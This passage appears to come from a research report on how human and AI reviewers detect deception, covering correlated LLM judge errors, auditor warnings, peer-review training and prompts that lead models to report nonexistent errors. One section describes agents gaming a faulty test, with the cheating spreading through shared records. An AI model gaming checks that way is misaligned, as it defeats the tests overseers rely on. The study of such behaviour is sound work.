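A second reviewer with unrelated errors would catch 218 of the 320 reports that the first one missed. A reviewer from a different model family would catch 144, and one from the same family only 102. These numbers are illustrative, because the models in both experiments were classifying ordinary text and nobody was trying to deceive them. A false report written to exploit a weakness that many models share could make their errors more correlated.

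Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel of k models is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, barely more often than its best member, who was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Human annotators also shared some errors with each other, but less often, and their effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8.

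Choosing more varied models helps only up to a point. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training runs.

This seems to conflict with Litvak's experiment on peer review, where pooling several systems raised the number of planted errors found from 71 to 93. But Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, while Kohli's panel voted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a large gap between these two ways of combining answers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

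For fraud detection, it may therefore be better to investigate anything a single reviewer flags than to wait for a majority. This raises more false alarms, so it works best when each flag points to something a person can quickly check.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up bad habits from each other, which makes their reports less independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

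Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. In one experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share who cheated from 96% to 68%. Most agents still cheated, perhaps because the record also showed them how to pass the test.

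Vaid then had GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents doing the work, review the submissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so resemblance didn't make the reviewer lenient here. But the cheats were visible in the code, and nobody had tried to disguise them. Vaid also doesn't report how often the reviewer rejected honest work, so its high detection rate could partly reflect a tendency to reject submissions in general.

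Catching the cheating did not stop it from spreading. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

A reviewer who approves a cheat can therefore do more harm than letting one bad report through, because the approval can make cheating more common in later work. But cheating doesn't always spread, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments used only programming tasks, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often this kind of spread starts in ordinary use.

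### What people do with an AI's accusation

A person may overrule an AI reviewer even when it correctly flags a document. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to judge short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Half of the accounts contained deliberate lies within a longer story. Participants also saw verdicts they believed came from an AI lie detector, but the experimenters had invented them so that 89% were right for one group and 54% for the other.

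With the more accurate detector, participants' final judgments had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone, so they would have done better to copy it. (An AUROC is not a percentage of correct answers.) With the less accurate detector, participants scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants resisted the accurate detector's accusations more than its "true" verdicts. On a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), they moved accusations about 17 points toward "true" on average, but moved "true" verdicts only about 3 points toward "lie". The more confident an accusation was, the further they moved it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse someone.

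Simple averaging could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose people give the detector 60% of the weight and their own opinion 40%, and their own opinion averages +18. An accusation of −25 then moves by 0.4 × (18 + 25), or about 17 points, and a "true" verdict of +25 moves by 0.4 × (18 − 25), or about −3. The 60% and the +18 were chosen to fit the results, so the match doesn't prove that people reasoned this way. But they may not have distrusted confidence itself. A more confident accusation is further from a trusting person's opinion, so averaging changes it more.

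Some doubt about accusations would also be sensible outside the experiment, because when lies are rare, even an accurate detector's accusations can be mostly wrong. Half of the statements in the experiment were lies, but the instructions said only that they came from a collection containing both lies and truthful statements. Participants who assumed that lies were rare would have had good reason to doubt an accusation.

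The participants had no money at stake. They also had no records to consult, so they could only weigh their own impression against the detector's output. Reviewers of accounts or agents' work can often check an accusation against other evidence before deciding whether to believe it.

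## Warning and training reviewers to expect deception

Telling reviewers to expect deception is an obvious way to help them catch it. A warning may only lower their threshold for suspecting deception, or it may raise their sensitivity by directing them to evidence they would have overlooked.

Signal detection theory shows what an instruction has to add. If a reviewer's existing evidence gives a sensitivity of d′₁, and the instruction supplies an independent cue with a sensitivity of d′₂, the best use of both gives

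d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.8 learns to use a new cue with a sensitivity (d′₂) of 0.6, their combined sensitivity rises to 1.0. An instruction to be suspicious supplies no new cue, so d′₂ is 0 and only the reviewer's threshold for calling a document deceptive changes, unless the warning makes the reviewer search harder.

### One instruction to 31 experienced auditors

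Hobson and colleagues tested a more specific instruction on 31 auditors, most of them current or retired partners or directors, with an average of 24 years' experience. For each of four companies, the auditors saw financial statements and read a transcript of the chief executive answering analysts' questions in 2007, in some cases with the audio. They then marked anything suspicious and decided whether the company was probably committing fraud. The researchers dropped three of the 124 judgments because the auditor already knew of trouble at the company.

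The companies came from a set of ten, five of which later corrected their accounts and faced a finding of fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit. The chief executives of those five were probably deceiving the analysts, but the researchers concede they can't be certain how much each one knew.

All the auditors learned that half the companies in the set were fraudulent, and that a chief executive's words and manner can help reveal deception. About half also learned what to look for. Their instructions explained that people often feel uneasy when they say something they know is untrue, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and that signs of this unease had helped to detect deception in these calls. After each verdict, these auditors rated how much unease the executive had felt. The experiment compared a general warning with the same warning plus specific instructions,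 and had no unwarned group.

| | General warning only | Specific instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud companies flagged | 13 of 30 (43%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| Other companies flagged | 5 of 29 (17%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Threshold c | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The last two rows are calculated from the counts. The threshold clearly fell, but the evidence for better sensitivity is weak. If d′ had stayed at 0.78, a hit rate of 70% would have come with a false alarm rate of about 40%, which is 11 or 12 of the 29 honest companies instead of 8. The apparent gain in sensitivity therefore depends on three or four judgments. Treating every judgment as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to +1.3 for the change in d′, so the true change could be zero.

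The passages that auditors marked as suspicious are stronger evidence. A researcher who did not know which auditors had received the instruction identified the sentences that concerned the subject of each fraud. Auditors who received it marked 32% of those sentences and the others marked 21%, while both groups marked about 15% of the remaining sentences. That gives a d′ of about 0.6 with the instruction and 0.2 without it. A lower threshold alone would have made the instructed auditors mark more of the remaining sentences too. But only 37 sentences at five companies concerned the frauds, so one or two unusual calls could account for much of the difference.

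The researchers also chose the calls in a way that favored the instruction. In eight of the ten, an earlier analysis of the executives' voices had found strong signs of unease at the fraud companies and weak signs at the others. In the other two, the signs were misleading. Unease would probably be a less reliable guide in an ordinary set of calls. Even though the researchers had selected the calls by voice, auditors who heard the audio did no better than those who only read the transcript. The instruction may have worked mainly by making it harder for auditors to explain away doubts they already had, rather than by helping them recognize unease. The researchers give a similar explanation.

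### Would the instruction help in ordinary audits?

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud. At the rates in the table, auditors with only the general warning would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag 169 honest companies. With the specific instruction, they would catch 14 and wrongly flag 270. About 5% of the flags would be correct in both cases. The instruction would be worthwhile if a missed fraud did more than roughly 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible when a flag only leads to more questions. Auditors who knew that fraud was this rare would presumably flag fewer companies than in this example.

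The instruction did not help audit students who had completed internships, who caught 50% of the fraud companies without it and 47% with it. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the auditors needed their experience to use the instruction. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none and learn only later not to "cry wolf". If so, the students may not yet have had a high threshold for the instruction to lower. The students' false alarm rates would help decide between the two explanations, but the researchers report only the students' results on fraud companies.

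### A warning with no advice

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a warning that gave people no cues for spotting fakes. They assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch a two-minute video about faking political news with AI, a video about making art with AI, or no video. The participants then judged eight news items, four real and four that the researchers had faked with AI.

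Participants had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake after watching the political video than after watching no video, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 54%. The increase applied to both real and fake items. Participants could barely tell real news from fake with or without the video, with an average sensitivity of 0.14 with it and 0.12 without it. The average threshold moved toward suspicion, from −0.07 without the video to −0.22 with it, but that difference was not statistically significant by itself.

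The video explained how easily someone could produce a fake but not how to recognize one, so it seems unlikely to have improved anyone's ability to tell fake from real. The participants also couldn't look up the stories, whereas a more suspicious auditor can at least ask for another document.

### Larger samples of the same test

Auditors who suspect fraud don't always ask for the right document. Goizueta Newsroom, the news service of Emory University's business school, describes an experiment by the accounting professor Kathryn Kadous and her colleagues. They asked 54 audit seniors, who plan and supervise much of an audit, to design tests of a company's revenue. The case contained signs of fraud and was modeled on a real fraud in which a company pushed excess goods onto a few distributors and recorded sales of goods it still held.

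Some of the seniors also learned of a serious weakness in the company's controls over recording revenue, which was unrelated to the planted fraud. They took the risk of fraud more seriously and made more changes to the standard tests. But most of the changes increased sample sizes, few targeted a particular risk, and their plans were lower in quality overall.

A larger sample may achieve little. Suppose five of a company's 500 customers are distributors that have taken excess goods. A random sample of 25 customers will include at least one of the five about 23% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 41% of the time. Even if the sample includes one, the distributor will probably confirm its debt truthfully when the auditor asks. The auditor has to ask whether the distributor can return the goods. Looking first at unusually large shipments in the last week of the quarter would also find these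 distributors much faster.

Real audits have the same weakness. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* reports that inspectors keep finding auditors who did not perform tests aimed specifically at the fraud risks.

Pointing out the evidence isn't always enough either. A research summary from IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, describes an experiment in which auditors generally failed to respond to a red flag. A prompt that helped them identify it led them to respond only when the audit already had a high fraud-risk rating. When the rating was low or medium, the auditors may have noticed the red flag but not thought it worth pursuing. If so, they needed a lower threshold for investigating as well as the prompt.

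### Thinking as the fraudster would

With some prompts, including Simon's successful one about management's goals, auditors have to work out for themselves where a fraud might be. The drawback is that auditors in that experiment who listed more irrelevant possibilities went on to propose more irrelevant checks.

A fraudster can also anticipate the audit. In a game described in *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, auditors concentrated on the accounts that usually carry the most risk, which leaves a manager free to cheat in the others. A prompt to consider what managers expected and how they would respond led auditors to use more of their resources, and almost all of the increase went to the supposedly low-risk accounts. Unlike the seniors, who only took larger samples, these auditors also changed where they looked.

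Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, compared strategic reasoning with group brainstorming. Practicing auditors planned their tests for a case with a high risk of fraud, and the researchers compared these plans with fraud experts' recommendations. Each method improved the plans, but using both was not significantly better than using one, possibly because they lead auditors to the same ideas.

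US auditing standards require a brainstorming session about fraud on every audit. According to *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment*, teams in an experiment produced fewer ideas but more good ones than their members had produced alone. Their ratings of fraud risk also rose, especially when fraud was present, which suggests that they became somewhat more sensitive to actual fraud as well as more suspicious in general. *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, a survey covering 179 real audits, found that the quality of sessions varied considerably. It also found some evidence that better sessions tied risk ratings more closely to the actual risk factors.

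*Evaluating the Intentionality of Identified Misstatements* (Hamilton, 2013) provides the clearest evidence that taking the other side's perspective improves sensitivity. Its 82 participants, all audit managers or senior managers, judged whether someone at a company had caused a misstatement deliberately, in circumstances that suggested either a high or a low risk of fraud. Only participants who considered the perspective of the person responsible thought intent more likely in the high-risk version than in the low-risk one. Suspicion alone would have raised the ratings in both versions, so taking that perspective seems to have helped participants use the evidence. However, the experiment used planted circumstances and did not test whether participants could find a concealed fraud.

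Warnings can also go to potential fraudsters. The University of Alabama describes research in which managers were less likely to commit fraud after learning that auditors try to anticipate manipulation. That lowers the base rate of fraud, even if auditors' sensitivity and threshold stay the same.

### Training peer reviewers

Training can teach reviewers what to look for more thoroughly than a one-line prompt can. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, assigned *BMJ* reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both courses covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a clinical trial. The reviewers assessed one paper before the training, another two to three months after it and a third about six months later. These were the three papers whose planted methodological errors *BMJ* reviewers mostly missed,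 so the trial tested how well reviewers detect honest errors.

| | Self-taught | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' earlier performance. Yet 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Their training may have partly lowered their threshold for rejecting a paper, which would help explain why they remained harsher when there was no longer clear evidence that they detected more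 errors.

All three papers deserved rejection, so Schroter and colleagues could not measure whether trained reviewers also rejected sound papers more often. The training was also very short. The researchers cite earlier observational evidence that reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics write better reviews, though people who choose such training may differ in other ways.

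Later research has added little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed ten randomized trials and found that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Its evidence on finding errors came from one trial, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, the same figures as for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods and results.

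### What this predicts for AI reviewers

A general warning should make an AI reviewer flag more honest documents as well as more deceptive ones, as it did with news readers and with the models that were told half the messages were lies. A specific instruction should help the reviewer tell deceptive documents from honest ones if it directs the reviewer to evidence it can examine.

Warnings may also lead models to report errors they have not found, which experienced auditors would not do. Developers train models to follow instructions, and the easiest way to follow an instruction to find an error is to report one. If a model is told that a document contains three errors, it may list three even if it can find fewer.

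### Telling a model how many errors to find

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested this with 123 short essay passages, each containing three to seven unintentional language errors. Six models received each passage with five prompts. One asked whether the text had errors, and another stated that it did. The other three gave an exact number of errors, which was correct in one prompt, two too high in another and two too low in the third.

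The table shows how many more errors each model reported than the passage contained, on average. Negative numbers mean that it reported too few.

| Model | Asked whether there are errors | Told there are errors | Told a number 2 too high | Told a number 2 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
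| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The four GPT and Claude models mostly reported the number of errors stated in the prompt. The two Gemini models largely ignored that number, but they reported too few errors with every prompt, so this wasn't a sign of better judgment. Stating only that errors existed had a much weaker effect, clearly increasing the count for just two models, by about half an error each.

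Telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the right ones. In a second test, with 83 of the passages, it raised the average score for matching the number of errors by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for correcting the right words by only 0.04. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first found only "theirselves". When the prompt stated that there were six errors, it reported "theirselves" again and added five false errors, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

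The stated number of errors works much like a threshold for what these models report. A high number makes them report weaker suspicions or invent errors. When the number was too low, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku located errors more accurately than with no number, probably because they kept the errors they were surest of. So a developer who tells an AI reviewer to find three problems in every report learns little when it finds three.

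Yang included no passages without errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a warning would lead a model to wrongly flag an error-free document. Other experiments found that models do flag correct material, though they didn't vary whether the model was told to expect an error. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), five older models checked 15 correct database queries and wrongly flagged between 0% and 47% of them. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 often flagged correct sentences when looking for errors in medical texts. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms only modestly.

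### Naming the bias

A developer can warn a model about its own judgment instead of about the document. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two such warnings in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. The first describes a particular bias to the model before it judges. In the second, which they call self-debiasing, the model judges first, then checks its verdict for signs of the bias and decides again. They compared both with criticism from a separate, smaller model trained to detect bias.

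Researchers tested three models for seven biases, with 500 cases for each, by asking them to choose the correct answer from a pair or short list. In the three tests that were new, the researchers had another model add invented citations, confident wording or professional formatting to a wrong answer, and make the correct answer look plainer or less certain. The cues were planted in wrong answers that nobody had written to deceive a reviewer. The table shows how often the models chose correctly when the wrong answer had invented citations.

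| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Warning that names the bias | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| Self-debiasing | 84.4% | 82.4% | 65.6% |
| Criticism from the separate model | 81.2% | 77.6% | 61.8% |

The ordinary prompt already told the models to avoid any bias and be as objective as possible, so this experiment, like the one with auditors, compared a specific warning with a general one. A further test with Claude points the same way. When Claude reviewed its verdicts for "any systematic bias", it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% when the instructions named the bias. But the general instructions worked just as well as the specific ones against two other biases, preferences for the first answer and for cheerful wording.

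Self-debiasing was the more reliable method across the seven tests. It improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. Warning the models beforehand helped most with invented citations, but slightly lowered all three models' scores when the wrong answer had professional formatting.

Claude's mistakes in the citation test show why reviewing an answer after choosing it can come too late. The warning corrected 62 of its 106 mistakes, while self-debiasing corrected only 28. When asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, Claude chose the answer that the paper had documented a link with vaccination. On review, it noted that the paper was fraudulent but kept the wrong answer, reasoning that it had chosen it for its relevance and not for its authority. Like the judge that deferred to an expert about the database migration,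 Claude had the decisive fact and didn't act on it.

### Does the warning improve judgment or only reverse the preference?

In each of the three new tests, the more impressive answer was always wrong, so a judge who knew nothing about the subject could get a perfect score by always choosing the plainer one. Gemma's rise from 51% to 75% is consistent with it having just started to choose the plainer answer three times out of four. A judge that did this would be right only 25% of the time if the true answers had the citations instead.

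Gemma probably did better than that. It was right 93% of the time in the test of confident wording, which drew on the same collection of questions, so it must have been able to pick out many of the correct answers. The warning may have helped it use that ability. But Yin and colleagues can't tell whether it did or whether the warning just made Gemma more likely to reject answers with citations, because they didn't include cases in which the better-supported answer was correct. Adding such cases would be easy and would show how many honest, well-documented answers the warned judge rejects.

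Instructing a model to carry out a particular check is more likely to raise its sensitivity, because the check can produce new evidence. This is how detailed instructions helped the coding agent that Zubeldia and colleagues tested. A warning about its own bias would not have specified which calculations to repeat. Similarly, the auditors who enlarged their samples knew that the risk was high but not which test would expose the fraud.

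Specific instructions cover only what their author thought of. An auditor who listens for unease may pay less attention to an executive who lies calmly, and a model with a list of checks may stop when it reaches the end. Researchers could measure this by giving AI reviewers the same mix of honest and deceptive reports with no warning, a general warning, an instruction that fits the deception, or an instruction that fits a different deception. If reviewers with the mismatched instruction caught fewer deceptive reports than those with no warning, the instruction would have narrowed their search. A deceiver who knew the instructions could then choose a method they didn't cover.
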